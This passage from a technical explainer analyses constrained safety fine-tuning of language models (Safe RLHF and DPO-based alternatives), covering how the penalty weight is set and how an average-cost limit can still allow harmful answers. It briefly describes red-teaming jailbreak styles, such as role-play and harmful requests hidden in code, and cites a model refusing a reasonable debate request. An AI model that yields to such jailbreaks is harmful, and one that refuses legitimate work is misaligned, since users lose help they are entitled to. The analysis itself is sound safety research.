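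Huang and colleagues note that alternating updates to the policy and the multiplier need not converge, even though the underlying problem is convex over all possible policies. Pandit and colleagues object that the known guarantees for such methods hold only for an average over the training iterations. Developers release the final model, which may exceed the cost limit if training oscillates, and averaging the parameters of the intermediate models doesn't produce a policy that the guarantee covers. A developer can still check the constraint directly for the final model on a given mix of prompts by drawing new samples and measuring their average cost.

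### Penalties with a fixed weight

A fixed weight avoids the oscillation of λ, but the developer has to guess the right value. In the two-response example, a weight of 2 nearly eliminates the dangerous answer, though a threshold of −1.5 would have allowed it one time in eight. With a weight of 0.5, the model still gives the dangerous answer more than half the time.

Pandit and colleagues, whose fixed penalty applies only above the threshold, maximise

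J_R − λ · max(J_C, 0),

plus the usual KL penalty. This is more forgiving than an ordinary fixed weight. In the example with a threshold of −1.5, any λ above 1.24 gives the same policy, because lowering the cost further brings no benefit once the constraint is met. The developer needs only a λ that is large enough.

Pandit and colleagues also prove that the best policy under this objective is at least as helpful as the best policy that meets the constraint, and that it exceeds the threshold by at most the largest possible difference in reward divided by λ. The excess is limited because the extra reward must offset the penalty. If rewards can differ by 20 points, a λ of 200 limits the excess to 0.1. Their experiments don't come with this guarantee, because they use a fixed "moderate" λ without calculating the range of rewards. A moderate λ may well be enough, but they can establish this only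 by trying it. The proof also concerns the exact optimum, which PPO does not reach.

Their claim that a Lagrangian approach cannot match this guarantee is too strong, because Huang and colleagues show that the policy that is optimal at the best λ meets the constraint exactly. The difference is that a Lagrangian method needs the right λ, while the new penalty needs only an upper bound on it. The drawback of the new penalty is that the weight on cost jumps between zero and its full value whenever the estimated average cost crosses the threshold, much like the bang-bang switching that gradual λ updates avoid.

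### Choosing the threshold

Dai and colleagues published these settings for their three rounds.

| Setting | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold (−d) | 0 | −3 | −3 |
| Starting λ | 1 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Step size for λ (α) | 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.04 |
| KL coefficient (β) | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Coefficient of the supervised term | 8 | 2 | 1 |

In their slides, Dai and colleagues use the cost model's zero point, the line between safe and unsafe responses, as the threshold. This explains the 0 in the first round, but neither the slides nor the paper gives a rule that leads to −3.

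One reason for a tighter threshold is that an average cost of exactly zero can leave half the answers dangerous, as in the two-response example. Another is that λ overshoots. If the average cost swings by a point or two around its target, a target of −3 keeps it below zero. A margin also leaves room for error in the moving average, which lags behind the current policy.

The main argument for a looser threshold is helpfulness. Du and colleagues varied the threshold while training with an adaptive λ and found that a higher one raised helpfulness and lowered harmlessness, as measured by the reward and cost models that Dai and colleagues released. They settled on 1.495 as a good compromise. A positive threshold would put the average response on the harmful side of Safe RLHF's scale, but thresholds from separately trained cost models are not directly comparable.

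A threshold can also be too strict for the model to meet, in which case λ keeps rising until it hits a cap or the reward no longer matters. *Constrained Group Relative Policy Optimization* (2026) required at least 75% correct answers on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, from a model with 1.5 billion parameters, 90% from one with 3 billion and 95% from one with 7 billion, because a smaller model could not have reached the higher figures. All the models met their limits on the training problems, but performance shifted slightly on other problems.

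Watching λ can help a developer distinguish these cases. If λ stays at its cap, this suggests that the threshold is too strict, the KL penalty too strong or the training too short. If λ settles at a moderate value, that value is the reward lost per point of cost when the threshold is tightened slightly. Deciding whether the tightening is worthwhile still requires knowing what a point of cost means in harmful responses.

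### The Safe RLHF experiment

In 2023, Dai and colleagues ran their experiment on their own reproduction of Alpaca-7B, a small model for the time. Three rounds produced one new model each, Beaver-v1, Beaver-v2 and Beaver-v3.

Safe RLHF red-teamed the latest model before the second and third rounds of fine-tuning and added the successful attacks to the training prompts. Some attacks asked the model to play a role, such as someone who thinks all Muslims are dangerous. Others asked for the advantages of something harmful or hid the harmful request inside a formatting instruction. Beaver-v1 would not judge directly whether race makes someone a good government official, but it could be induced to write a Python program that did.

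The crowdworkers judged 53.08% of Alpaca-7B's responses to the evaluation prompts harmful, compared with 2.45% of Beaver-v3's. This is the work's main safety result, and it relies on human judges instead of the cost model used to train the policy.

The researchers also had people and GPT-4 compare pairs of models and converted the results into Elo scores, as used in chess. Beaver-v3 scored higher than Alpaca-7B on both measures.

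| Measure | Judge | Elo gain over Alpaca-7B | Implied win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness | Human | +363.86 | 89% |
| Helpfulness | GPT-4 | +244.91 | 80% |
| Harmlessness | Human | +237.98 | 80% |
| Harmlessness | GPT-4 | +268.31 | 82% |

The win rates assume the usual Elo scale, on which a lead of 400 points means ten wins for every loss. Gains on both measures are possible because Alpaca-7B was a weak assistant as well as an unsafe one, so its ordinary answers had plenty of room to improve.

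GPT-4's harmlessness scores partly reflect helpfulness. Its instructions told it to prefer the response that "follows the user's instructions and provides harmless information", and said that an already safe response should try to be more helpful. A plain refusal may therefore lose to a more helpful safe answer.

GPT-4 also judged the comparison between the adaptive λ and fixed weights. Dai and colleagues trained policies on R − νC with ν fixed at 0.01, 0.5, 1, 2, 5, 10 or 100. Weights of 0.01 and 0.5 favoured helpfulness at the expense of harmlessness, and weights of 5 and above did the opposite. Weights of 1 and 2 produced more balanced policies, but these improved less over Alpaca-7B than the Safe RLHF policy did.

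This result is hard to explain, because if Safe RLHF converges to a fixed-weight penalty, a run with the right fixed weight should do just as well. A coarse grid of weights could miss the best balance between the two goals, but Safe RLHF should still land on the curve that the fixed-weight runs trace out, and its result lies beyond that curve. The path of training may matter, since λ can be high early on, when the policy is most harmful, and low later. The KL penalty may also differ, because its effective strength in Safe RLHF changes with λ. Ordinary variation between runs could also explain the result. Dai and colleagues report no repeated runs that would separate these explanations.

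Ji and colleagues' experiments on Qwen2-VL-7B, a model that reads images, add some support for the adaptive λ. With a fixed weight, the win rates for helpfulness and safety depended heavily on the value they chose, and extreme values made the model produce gibberish. With the adaptive λ, both win rates stayed at about 70% whatever the starting value, as judged by GPT-4o. This is good evidence that the adaptive method needs less tuning of the weight, but weaker evidence on whether it beats a well-chosen fixed weight.

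Several things could have produced the fall from 53.08% to 2.45%. Over the three rounds, the researchers changed the prompts, the reward and cost models, the threshold, the starting λ and the strength of the supervised term, and each round began from a safer model. They compared Safe RLHF with ordinary RLHF on a single combined preference, using responses from the first round, and ordinary RLHF improved harmlessness much less. But they did not run three rounds of ordinary RLHF with the same red-teaming, or three rounds of Safe RLHF without it. They also did not vary the threshold on its own, so the experiment does not show how much of the improvement came from moving it to −3.

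The evaluation prompts covered the 14 harm categories and included a tenth of the prompts from each red-teaming phase. Those attacks targeted Beaver-v1 and Beaver-v2, and the researchers report no new attacks on Beaver-v3. The 2.45% therefore describes how the final model handled single-turn prompts written before it existed. It does not measure how often the model would fail against someone looking for weaknesses specific to it, or how often it would respond harmfully if asked the same question a thousand times.

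The researchers also did not measure refusals of reasonable requests separately. When asked to explain the advantages of restricting access to education, Beaver-v2 listed some, but Beaver-v3 refused because the idea goes against equitable education. The researchers present the refusal as an improvement, but a student preparing for a debate would have found Beaver-v2's answer more useful.

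## Meeting the same constraint without reinforcement learning

Safe RLHF's training loop takes up a lot of memory because it has to hold the policy, the reference model, the reward model, the cost model and further networks that estimate the advantages. Du and colleagues report that Safe RLHF does not fit on the single 96 GB graphics processor they used for almost all of their experiments. The oscillation of λ adds to the compute required, since a developer may have to repeat a run with other settings. Several groups have therefore tried to solve the same constrained problem by supervised training on comparisons, or without training the policy any further.

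### Direct preference optimisation

Direct preference optimisation (DPO), which Rafailov and colleagues introduced in 2023, trains a policy on human comparisons without a separate reward model. It starts from the exponential form of the ideal policy. Solving that formula for the reward gives

R(y, x) = β · log(π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)) + β · log Z(x).

The Bradley–Terry model needs only the difference between the rewards of two responses to the same prompt. Z(x) is the same for both responses, so it cancels, and the rest can be computed from the policy and the reference model. For a pair in which the judge preferred A to B, the DPO loss is

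−log σ(β · log(π(A) / π_ref(A)) − β · log(π(B) / π_ref(B))).

Suppose β is 0.1 and the policy makes A ten times as probable as the reference model does, and B a tenth as probable. The difference inside σ is then 0.46, so the predicted probability that judges prefer A is 61%. Training adjusts the policy until such predictions fit the recorded comparisons.

The constrained problem requires comparisons made according to R − λC, which nobody has collected. Annotators ranked the responses separately for helpfulness and harm, and any combined ranking would depend on λ. The methods below differ mainly in how they work without these comparisons and how they choose λ.

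### Finding λ before training

A developer can find the best λ without training any policy. Let τ be the threshold, and take the ideal policy for some λ. The exponential form implies that β · log(π / π_ref) equals R − λC − β · log Z(x). If we subtract this KL term from R − λC, only β · log Z(x) remains, whichever response we look at. Averaging over prompts and adding λτ gives the dual function:

g(λ) = β · E_x[log E_y[exp((R(y, x) − λC(y, x)) / β)]] + λτ, with y drawn from π_ref.

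The inner average is taken over the reference model's responses, so the developer can sample those once, score them, and then calculate g for any λ from the stored scores. The slope of g at λ is τ minus the average cost of the ideal policy for that λ. Because g is convex, a simple search finds its lowest point, where the average cost equals the threshold τ. If the slope is already positive at λ = 0, the average cost is below the threshold without any penalty, and the best λ is zero.

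In the previous section's example, the reference model gave a refusal (reward 0, cost −2) or a dangerous answer (reward 3, cost 2) with probability one half each, and β was 1. With a threshold of 0, the dual function takes these values.

| λ | g(λ) | Average cost of the ideal policy |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.36 | 1.81 |
| 0.5 | 1.62 | 0.92 |
| 0.75 | 1.50 | 0.00 |
| 1 | 1.62 | −0.92 |
| 1.5 | 2.36 | −1.81 |

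The lowest point is at λ = 0.75, which gradual updates would also approach. Changing the threshold τ affects only the term λτ, so the developer can reuse the same scores.

### Why one multiplier is enough

For any λ ≥ 0, g(λ) is at least as high as the objective (average reward minus the KL penalty) of every policy that meets the threshold. Such a policy has an average cost of at most τ, so the λ terms never lower its total, and g(λ) is the highest total that any policy reaches. The lowest value of g over λ ≥ 0 is therefore an upper bound on the objective that constrained training can achieve.

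Strong duality means that some policy reaches this ceiling, which is 1.5 in the example. The policy that gives each response half the time has an average reward of 1.5, no KL penalty because it equals the reference model, and an average cost of exactly 0.

The constraint can be met without reinforcement learning because it applies to average cost. If a developer tosses a coin to decide which of two policies answers, the mixture's average cost is halfway between theirs, and its objective is at least the average of their objectives. The problem is therefore convex, and the only other requirement is Slater's condition, that some policy has an average cost strictly below the threshold. In *Stepwise Alignment for Constrained Language Model Policy Optimization*, Wachi, Tran and colleagues (2024) consider this easy to meet, since a model that refuses every doubtful request would satisfy it. A per-response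 constraint cannot satisfy Slater's condition, because it requires the share of harmful responses to be zero and no policy can go below that.

The argument covers all probability distributions over responses. A network with a fixed architecture can represent only some of them, and Du and colleagues point out that the constrained problem can then be non-convex.

### Relabelling the comparisons

Constrained DPO (C-DPO) uses a reward model and a cost model to create the missing comparisons. In *Enhancing LLM Safety via Constrained Direct Preference Optimization*, Liu, Zheng and Sun (2024) fix λ, score both responses in each pair by R − λC, and draw a new winner with the Bradley–Terry probabilities. In the example, the dangerous answer would win 73% of the time at λ = 0.5, and the refusal would win 73% of the time at λ = 1. They run DPO on the relabelled pairs, estimate the average cost of the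 resulting policy, adjust λ and repeat.

They tested the method on Llama-2-7B with a threshold of 0. The scores below, from reward and cost models, are averages over five responses to each of 2,000 prompts from the BeaverTails test set.

| Policy | Average reward | Average cost |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning only | 1.78 | 10.63 |
| DPO for helpfulness | 6.16 | 12.45 |
| Beaver-v1 (Safe RLHF) | 0.39 | −11.64 |
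| C-DPO, λ = 1 | 2.90 | −9.47 |
| C-DPO, λ = 0.4 | 4.26 | −0.58 |

Liu and colleagues conclude that C-DPO gets much higher rewards than Safe RLHF under the same constraint. This comparison overstates C-DPO's advantage, because Beaver-v1, the Safe RLHF model, ended up more than 11 points below the threshold and presumably gave up reward to get there. The C-DPO run with λ = 1 is a fairer comparison and still has a higher reward than Beaver-v1, but the two policies also started from different models.

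C-DPO needs a full DPO run for each value of λ tested. Huang and colleagues also object that the λ update does not prevent λ from falling below zero. This can happen when the constraint has slack, and the combined score then rewards harm.

MoCAN first finds λ by minimising the dual function, then relabels the pairs and runs DPO once. The experiments used 128 Alpaca-7B responses to each of 1,000 prompts, scored with the reward and cost models released after the first round of Safe RLHF. The constraint requires the policy's average cost to be at least a chosen margin below the reference model's, rather than below an absolute threshold.

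They tried margins from −1.4 to 5.4 points and trained a policy with the λ for each. The dual function predicted the improvement in average cost well, and the policies nearly met their constraints. They used the same cost model to set λ, relabel the training pairs and measure the result, so this is good evidence that the optimisation works, but it doesn't show whether people would judge the outputs less harmful. With GPT-4 Turbo as the judge, MoCAN was the safest of the methods they compared, including Beaver-v1, at any given level of helpfulness.

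Huang and colleagues' second method, PeCAN, uses no reward or cost model. They train one policy with DPO on the helpfulness rankings and another on the harm rankings, and use each policy's log-ratio to the reference model as a score. PeCAN did slightly worse than MoCAN, which they attribute to inaccurate log-ratios.

They also prove that modest errors in the scorers cause only modest violations of the constraint. The proof assumes that the best policy remains feasible under the estimated cost model, which Du and colleagues consider hard to verify. It also measures the scorers' errors on the reference model's responses, not on the trained policy's.

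### Helpfulness first, then safety

The exponential form also lets a developer train a model for reward and then train the result for low cost. Since exp((R − λC) / β) equals exp(R / β) times exp(−λC / β), this gives the same ideal policy as training for both together. In the example, the helpfulness stage raises the odds of the dangerous answer from even to about 20 to 1. With λ = 0.75, the safety stage divides those odds by e³, also about 20, which makes them even again.

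Wachi and colleagues call this stepwise alignment, or SACPO. The safety stage uses the helpfulness-trained policy as its reference model, and the KL coefficient becomes β/λ. The two stages can use different datasets and training methods, and neither needs a combined ranking.

SACPO has no procedure for finding λ. Wachi and colleagues tried a range of values of β/λ and plotted the resulting trade-offs. Their variant P-SACPO averages the parameters of the helpfulness-trained policy with those of a policy trained with a deliberately large λ, in proportions of 25, 50 or 75%. Averaging takes little compute, but the averaged network is not the ideal policy for any particular λ, and they offer no guarantee for it.

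"Stepwise Alignment for Constrained Language Model Policy Optimization" tests its method, SACPO, on Alpaca-7B. GPT-4 compared the fine-tuned models with the original, using 129 harmless prompts to judge helpfulness and 83 red-teaming prompts to judge safety. The prompts were separate because safe models had seemed more helpful than they were when the same risky prompts served for both. SACPO with DPO in the safety stage beat the Safe RLHF models on both measures. SACPO performed much worse when the safety stage used a method that learns from single responses marked desirable or undesirable. The order of the stages made little difference, as the theory predicts, except at β/λ = 0.01.

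Their bound on how far the policy can violate the constraint assumes that reward and cost are linear functions of known features. The bound grows exponentially with the error in λ. With β at 0.1 and scores between −5 and 5, an error of 0.1 in λ multiplies it by about 22,000. The average cost can't be off by more than 10 points on this scale, so the bound is useful only if λ is almost exactly right.

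Du and colleagues derive nearly the same training procedure differently in their primal-dual DPO (PD-DPO). They express the difference in cost between two responses in terms of the policy being trained and a helpfulness-trained policy, then fit the policy being trained to the harm rankings. The reference model's probabilities cancel out of the loss, leaving the loss that SACPO uses in its safety stage when both its stages use DPO. For the same λ and β, the two methods therefore have the same objective. Du and colleagues nevertheless report that PD-DPO with a fixed λ beats SACPO, so the advantage must come from the settings, the point where training starts or chance.

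PD-DPO adds a rule for updating λ. After each round, human judges repeatedly label responses from the current policy as safe or unsafe, and a formula converts the share of "unsafe" verdicts on each response into an estimate of its cost. This would take a great many verdicts, because a response with a cost of 5 would get a "safe" verdict only about once in 150 times, and if every verdict is "unsafe", the formula gives an infinite cost.

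Du and colleagues prove that, with high probability, the constraint violation shrinks towards zero as the number of rounds, the number of verdicts and the coverage of the comparisons increase. They assume Slater's condition and a known upper limit on the best λ, and the guarantee applies to a policy drawn at random from all the rounds. Their bound on the violation grows with the number of possible prompts and responses. A vocabulary of 32,000 tokens allows more than 10⁴⁵⁰ responses of 100 tokens, so no realistic dataset makes the bound small. A version that collects new comparisons during training removes the coverage requirement, but its bound still grows with the number of possible prompts and responses.

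In their experiments, Du and colleagues replaced the human verdicts with simpler ways of setting λ. In one set of experiments, they fixed λ at 1, 2, 3 or 4. In the other, they continued training from the λ = 2 policy and updated λ using a cost model that Dai and colleagues had released, which took less than an hour on four processors. All policies started from Alpaca-7B. With the Safe RLHF reward and cost models as judges, both versions beat every other method on TruthfulQA, a benchmark of questions that invite common misconceptions. On the Safe RLHF test prompts, Beaver-v3 remained ahead.

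### Reordering the pairs

SafeDPO, which Kim and colleagues proposed in 2025, needs no multiplier. As *BSO* (2026) describes it, SafeDPO uses yes-or-no safety labels and swaps the winner and loser of a pair when only the loser is safe. Ordinary DPO on the modified pairs then always favours the safe response. SafeDPO also adds a margin, which *BSO* calls a heuristic, to the loss for pairs with one safe and one unsafe response.

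Du and colleagues count SafeDPO among the methods that aim at an average constraint. But its training data contain no threshold and no weighting of harm against helpfulness, and they rank a safe response above an unsafe one however helpful the unsafe one is. This is closer in spirit to the per-response constraint, though SafeDPO does not enforce one. On this description, the ranking of two unsafe responses stays unchanged, so training still favours the more helpful one. SafeDPO's main attraction is that it trains only one model. Du and colleagues found that it performed clearly worse than PD-DPO on Alpaca-7B.

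### Choosing among samples

*Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* introduces LARA, which leaves the policy's parameters unchanged. LARA finds λ by minimising the dual function on a small set of prompts, then uses R − λC to choose between responses at inference time. With best-of-N sampling, the model generates N responses and the system returns the one with the highest score. This avoids retraining, but the system must generate and score N responses to every prompt.

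The paper's claim that best-of-N solves the expected-cost problem exactly is too strong, because the best λ is optimal for the ideal policy, and picking the top-scoring response from a few samples gives a different distribution. In the two-response example with N = 4, the system gives the dangerous answer 15 times in 16 when λ is just below 0.75 and once in 16 when it is just above. The average cost drops from 1.75 to −1.75, while the ideal policy's cost hardly changes. With many prompts and varied responses, such jumps largely average out. In tests on Llama-3.2-3B and Qwen-2.5-3B, the chosen λ was close to the boundary between violating and meeting the threshold, and a check on Llama-3.1-8B showed the same pattern.

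For Llama-3.2-3B, λ came out at 0.6. The Safe RLHF reward and cost models rated best-of-N with this λ more helpful than SafeDPO and about as harmless, but Safe RLHF itself had the best trade-off. GPT-4o-mini scored the same responses from 1 to 10, and its scores barely differed between λ = 0, 0.6 and 2. LARA's developers argue that GPT-4o-mini conflates helpfulness and harmlessness, since its ratings of the two had a correlation of 0.73, against 0.13 for the reward and cost models. That may be right, but it may also be that a higher λ mostly improves the Safe RLHF cost model's scores and not those of other judges.

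LARA can also guide the choice of each token, but its developers do not claim an exact link between this use and the constraint. The token-level versions were less helpful than the model with no safety or preference training.

The methods compare as follows.

| Method | Models to train | Choice of λ in the experiments | Constraint |
|---|---|---|---|
| C-DPO | Reward model, cost model, policy | Adjusted between DPO runs | Average cost |
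| MoCAN | Reward model, cost model, policy | Minimum of the dual function | Average cost, relative to the reference model |
| SACPO | Helpfulness-trained policy, final policy | Range of values tried | Average cost in theory, no threshold in the experiments |
| PD-DPO | Helpfulness-trained policy, final policy | Fixed, or updated with an existing cost model | Average cost |
| SafeDPO | Policy | None | No explicit threshold |
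| LARA | Reward model, cost model | Minimum of the dual function | Average cost |

### What a λ from old samples can miss

LARA's estimate of λ provably approaches the best value as the numbers of prompts and responses grow, but the constants in the proof are enormous. With scores between −5 and 5, β at 1 and λ between 0 and 1, it would take more than 10³⁵ responses per prompt to bring one of the error terms below 1. In practice, far fewer seem to be enough. Huang and colleagues found that λ stabilized after about 600 prompts, but that it came out too high with fewer than 100 responses per prompt, especially for strict margins. Small samples probably contain too few of the very safe responses that a strict margin requires, so the calculation gives a larger penalty to make up for them.

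An error in that direction only reduces helpfulness. The opposite error, setting λ too low, is possible when the reference model rarely gives harmful answers. Suppose the model gives the dangerous answer once in 1,000 tries and refuses otherwise, with β = 0.1 and a threshold of 0. A sample of 128 responses contains no dangerous answer for 88% of prompts. Over many such prompts, the estimated average cost at λ = 0 is about −1.5, so the calculation sets λ to 0. But at λ = 0 the ideal policy gives the dangerous answer almost every time, because that answer's 3-point reward advantage multiplies its odds by e³⁰. The correct λ is about 0.58.

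This problem did not appear with Alpaca-7B, since about half of its responses were harmful. Offline training also partly hides the problem, because comparisons drawn from the same reference model seldom include the dangerous answer, so DPO does little to make that answer more likely. A later round of reinforcement learning with the same λ could find the answer, since it keeps sampling from the changing policy.

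The estimate also depends on the calibration prompts. LARA's developers suggest resampling those prompts many times and using one of the higher resulting values of λ, but they have not analysed how much protection this gives. Resampling cannot add responses that the reference model did not produce in the original sample.

Even with the correct λ, the trained network may not match the ideal policy. *Improving Safety Alignment via Balanced Direct Preference Optimization* (Zhao, Wang et al., 2026) reports that safety training with DPO overfits severely, and links this to uneven learning from the preferred and rejected responses. When λ is fixed in advance, training does not correct the policy if its average cost exceeds the threshold, so the developer may have to retrain with a larger λ.

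## How many harmful outputs a satisfied average allows

A policy whose average cost ends up below the threshold after training can still give harmful answers, even ones that the cost model correctly scores as harmful, as long as its other answers score low enough to offset them.

Peng and colleagues illustrate this with two prompts. One response has a cost of −10, far on the safe side, and the other has a cost of +5, which counts as harmful. The average is −2.5, so together they meet a threshold of 0. This is safety compensation, which an earlier version of the paper called "safety interference".

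Compensation can also make the safe answers worse. In the abstract of the NeurIPS 2025 version of their paper, Peng and colleagues warn that some responses become "overly restrictive" while others remain unsafe. A policy can lower its average cost by making an already safe answer more cautious, which adds almost nothing to safety. Under the Bradley–Terry assumption, the probability that a judge finds a response with a cost of −10 less harmful than the borderline one is 99.995%. Moving that response to −20 raises the probability by less than 0.005 percentage points, but it allows another response's cost to be ten points higher with the same average.

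Peng and colleagues also give an example from a model they trained under the expected-cost constraint. It answered questions about crime fairly safely, but when asked about posting prank videos about the police on YouTube, it failed to make clear that this harms society and may be illegal. One example cannot show that the safe answers led to the unsafe one, since a small model may be worse at spotting less obvious harms.

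### The largest harmful share

Let p be the share of responses with a cost above zero, M the average cost of those responses, and −a the average cost of all the others. The policy's average cost is then pM − (1 − p)a. If this must be at most −d, solving for p gives

p ≤ (a − d) / (a + M).

The limit depends only on the average cost in each group, so it holds however the costs vary within the groups. With a = 12 and M = 20, up to 37.5% of responses can be harmful at a threshold of 0, up to 28.1% at −3, and up to 6.25% at −10.

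The values a = 12 and M = 20 are roughly realistic for the cost model that Dai and colleagues released after their first round. When Peng and colleagues used it to score Alpaca-7B's responses to a set of test prompts, it rated 56.01% of them harmful, and the average cost was 6.24. With these values of a and M, the same harmful share would give an average of 5.92.

The limit changes a good deal with both averages.

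| Threshold | Safe responses average −12, harmful ones +20 | Safe responses average −20, harmful ones +20 | Safe responses average −12, harmful ones +5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 37.5% | 50.0% | 70.6% |
| −3 | 28.1% | 42.5% | 52.9% |
| −10 | 6.25% | 25.0% | 11.8% |

The middle column shows that a policy can give harmful answers more often if its safe answers get lower scores. The last column shows that milder harms can be more frequent, which is reasonable if a score of 5 means less harm than a score of 20. But a grave harm can also get a low positive score if workers disagree about it.

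A developer could use the formula in reverse to choose a threshold for a target share of harmful responses. With a = 12 and M = 20, limiting that share to 1% requires a threshold of −11.68. A policy that never gave a harmful response would average −12, only 0.32 lower, which leaves almost no margin for error. If the safe responses averaged −12.5 instead, the same threshold would allow 2.5% of responses to be harmful. The average for safe responses also moves during training, so a threshold that was right for the starting model may be far too loose by the end. The parameter d controls the probability of harm, as Dai and colleagues intended, only while both group averages stay fixed.

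### Harmful outputs that come up rarely

The constraint is even weaker against rare outputs. Suppose that a policy's responses cost −12 except for one in 100,000, which costs +20. That response raises the average by 32/100,000, or about 0.0003 points. To push the average above a threshold of 0, it would have to cost more than about 1.2 million, whereas learned scores run to tens. Even at a threshold of −10, it would have to cost more than about 200,000.

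A service that gives ten million answers a day would produce about a hundred such responses. Whether that is acceptable depends on what they contain. The average cost would be nearly the same for a hundred insults, which are a nuisance, as for a hundred sets of workable instructions for a serious attack, which could be a disaster.

A training run may not even produce the rare response. In the first round of Safe RLHF, Dai and colleagues made three passes through 5,318 prompts and drew two responses to each prompt on each pass, about 32,000 in all. A response that comes up once in 100,000 tries has a 27% chance of appearing at least once among them. If it does appear in a batch of 128 responses that otherwise all cost −12, it raises the batch average only to −11.75, and λ keeps falling.

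*Extreme Value Policy Optimization for Safe Reinforcement Learning* makes the same criticism of constrained reinforcement learning in general, that limits on expected cumulative cost do not account for rare, high-impact events.

### Dilution by harmless prompts

Adding harmless prompts can bring the average cost below the threshold without changing how the policy answers harmful ones. Suppose its responses to harmful requests have an average cost of +8 and its responses to harmless requests average −10. On an equal mix of the two, the average is −1, which meets a threshold of 0 but not a threshold of −3. The same policy would meet the −3 threshold if harmful requests made up less than about 39% of the prompts.

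The prompt mix in Safe RLHF changed enough for this to matter. In the first round, about two thirds of the prompts were safety-related prompts that the researchers counted as unsolved. If the policy averaged −10 on the rest, it could average at most +5.2 on the unsolved prompts and still meet the threshold of 0. In the third round, unsolved and red-teaming prompts together made up 28% of the mix. With −10 on the rest, the policy could average up to +14.6 on these difficult prompts and still meet the threshold of −3. On this assumption, the third round allowed much worse behaviour on the prompts that mattered most, despite its lower threshold. Dai and colleagues had good reasons for changing the mix, since their models had solved most of the earlier prompts and they wanted a balance.

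Peng and colleagues show the effect with a single model, Alpaca-7B. They put together three sets of training prompts and scored the model's responses to each before any safety training. The average cost was above the threshold on one set, close to it on another and below it on the third. A developer who checked the constraint only on the third set would have concluded that Alpaca-7B needed no safety training.

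Dilution also affects training, because all prompts share one λ. In the earlier example of a refusal (cost −2) and a dangerous answer (cost 2), a threshold of 0 led to λ = 0.75, and the policy gave the dangerous answer half the time. If training also includes one harmless prompt for every risky one, and every response to the harmless prompts has a cost of −2, the constraint is met without any penalty. The average cost on the risky prompts is then 1.81, so the overall average is slightly below zero. The best λ is therefore zero, and the policy gives the dangerous answer to risky prompts 95.3% of the time.

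Developers can average over risky prompts only, or set a separate limit for each kind of request, so that harmless responses to ordinary prompts don't offset harmful responses to risky ones. They then have to decide in advance which prompts are risky, and harmless responses can still offset harmful ones within each group.

### Why training may do better than the limit

The calculations so far describe the worst policies the constraint permits, which training does not optimize for. For any positive λ, the cost term penalizes each harmful response separately.

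Compare a harmful and a safe answer to the same prompt. Let ΔR be the harmful answer's lead in reward and ΔC its extra cost. From the exponential form of the ideal policy, the odds of the harmful answer against the safe one are

odds under the reference model × exp((ΔR − λ · ΔC) / β).

If the two answers have equal rewards and costs of +20 and −12, ΔC is 32. With λ = 1 and β = 0.1, training multiplies the odds of the harmful answer by e^(−320), which makes it practically impossible. The same factor applies whether the reference model gave the harmful answer half the time or once in 100,000 tries. The factor shrinks exponentially as the cost rises, so the worst-scoring responses lose the most probability. A policy close to this ideal would have a very thin tail, even though the constraint applies only to the average cost.

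The human evaluation of Safe RLHF is consistent with this argument. With a = 12 and M = 20, a threshold of −3 would allow up to 28.1% of responses to be harmful, but Dai and colleagues' crowdworkers judged only 2.45% of Beaver-v3's responses harmful. The two percentages are not strictly comparable because the evaluation prompts differed from the training mix. Even so, a model trained under an expected-cost constraint can do far better than the constraint requires.

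The argument depends on the size of λ and on the rewards. The table below shows how often the ideal policy gives the harmful answer (cost +20) instead of the safe one (cost −12) when the reference model gives each answer half the time and β is 0.1.

| λ | Both answers have the same reward | The harmful answer's reward is 3 points higher |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Practically never | Practically never |
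| 0.1 | Practically never | 11.9% |
| 0.01 | 3.9% | Practically always |
| 0.001 | 42.1% | Practically always |
| 0 | 50% | Practically always |

### When the harmful answer is also more helpful

The right-hand column is more realistic for risky requests, where the answer that does more of what the user asked is often the harmful one.

The ideal policy then favours the harmful answer whenever ΔR is greater than λ · ΔC. In the table, the switch happens at λ = 3/32, or about 0.094. At λ = 1, an answer with a 3-point lead in reward is favoured only if its cost is less than 3 points higher than that of the safe alternative. This rules out flagrant harms but not disputed ones. For example, an answer with a cost of 0.4 would still be favoured over a refusal with a cost of −1, since the difference of 1.4 is well below 3.

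Training also adjusts λ until the average cost reaches the threshold, rather than holding it at a value like 1. For the two answers in the right-hand column and a threshold of 0, λ settles at about 0.095. The policy then gives the harmful answer 37.5% of the time, which is the limit from the formula. In this idealised setting, the policy reaches the limit because its average cost equals the threshold whenever the best λ is above zero. Its harmful share must then equal (a − d) / (a + M), with a and M calculated from its own responses.

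With many prompts, λ determines which ones get harmful answers. These answers disappear first from prompts where they add little reward for their cost and persist where they add the most. A user who asks for something dangerous is therefore more likely to get a full answer if the phrasing makes that answer look especially helpful.

If λ were slightly higher, at 0.12, the policy in the example would give the harmful answer only about twice in 10,000 tries. But its average cost would then be almost −12, far below the threshold, so standard updates would lower λ again.

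Real runs seem to do better than the limit because they do not reach this equilibrium. Dai and colleagues trained Beaver-v1 with a threshold of 0, but Peng and colleagues measured an average cost of −12.50 for it on their test prompts, and Liu and colleagues measured −11.64 on other prompts. Neither average was measured on the training mix, so the comparison with the threshold is rough. Still, a gap of this size suggests that the model's safety came largely from its cost falling well below the threshold, which the method does not guarantee.

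### When λ is close to zero

Safe RLHF deliberately lowers λ once the policy meets the threshold. Dai and colleagues describe this as a way to avoid over-optimising for harmlessness, and say that by the third round training mostly maintained the existing level of safety because the model was already safe enough. Lowering λ recovers helpfulness, but it does so by weakening the penalty that suppresses harmful answers.

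The penalty can fade quickly. If the average cost stays at −12.5 under the first round's settings, a threshold of 0 and a step size of 0.01, λ falls from 1 to 0.1 in about 70 updates. At 0.1, the table's harmful answer with a 3-point lead comes up 11.9% of the time in the ideal policy. The actual policy takes time to move toward that rate and won't reach it if training ends soon enough. A longer run could therefore produce a less safe model under the same threshold.

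Peng and colleagues began with a model whose average cost already met the threshold, although the cost model rated nearly half of its responses unsafe. Training under the average constraint did not make its responses any safer. They ran the training five times with different random seeds, so an unlucky run probably does not explain the result.

The theory predicts this, since λ keeps falling and reward comes to dominate. An earlier version of the paper describes the number of unsafe responses as rising during such training, for the same reason. Across the three prompt sets that Peng and colleagues used to compare methods, about a third of the responses in each batch were still unsafe in the last steps of Safe RLHF, compared with only a few under the stricter method they propose.

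A floor under λ can prevent the penalty from disappearing, but the developer has to guess a suitable value for it.

### When the score or the training falls short

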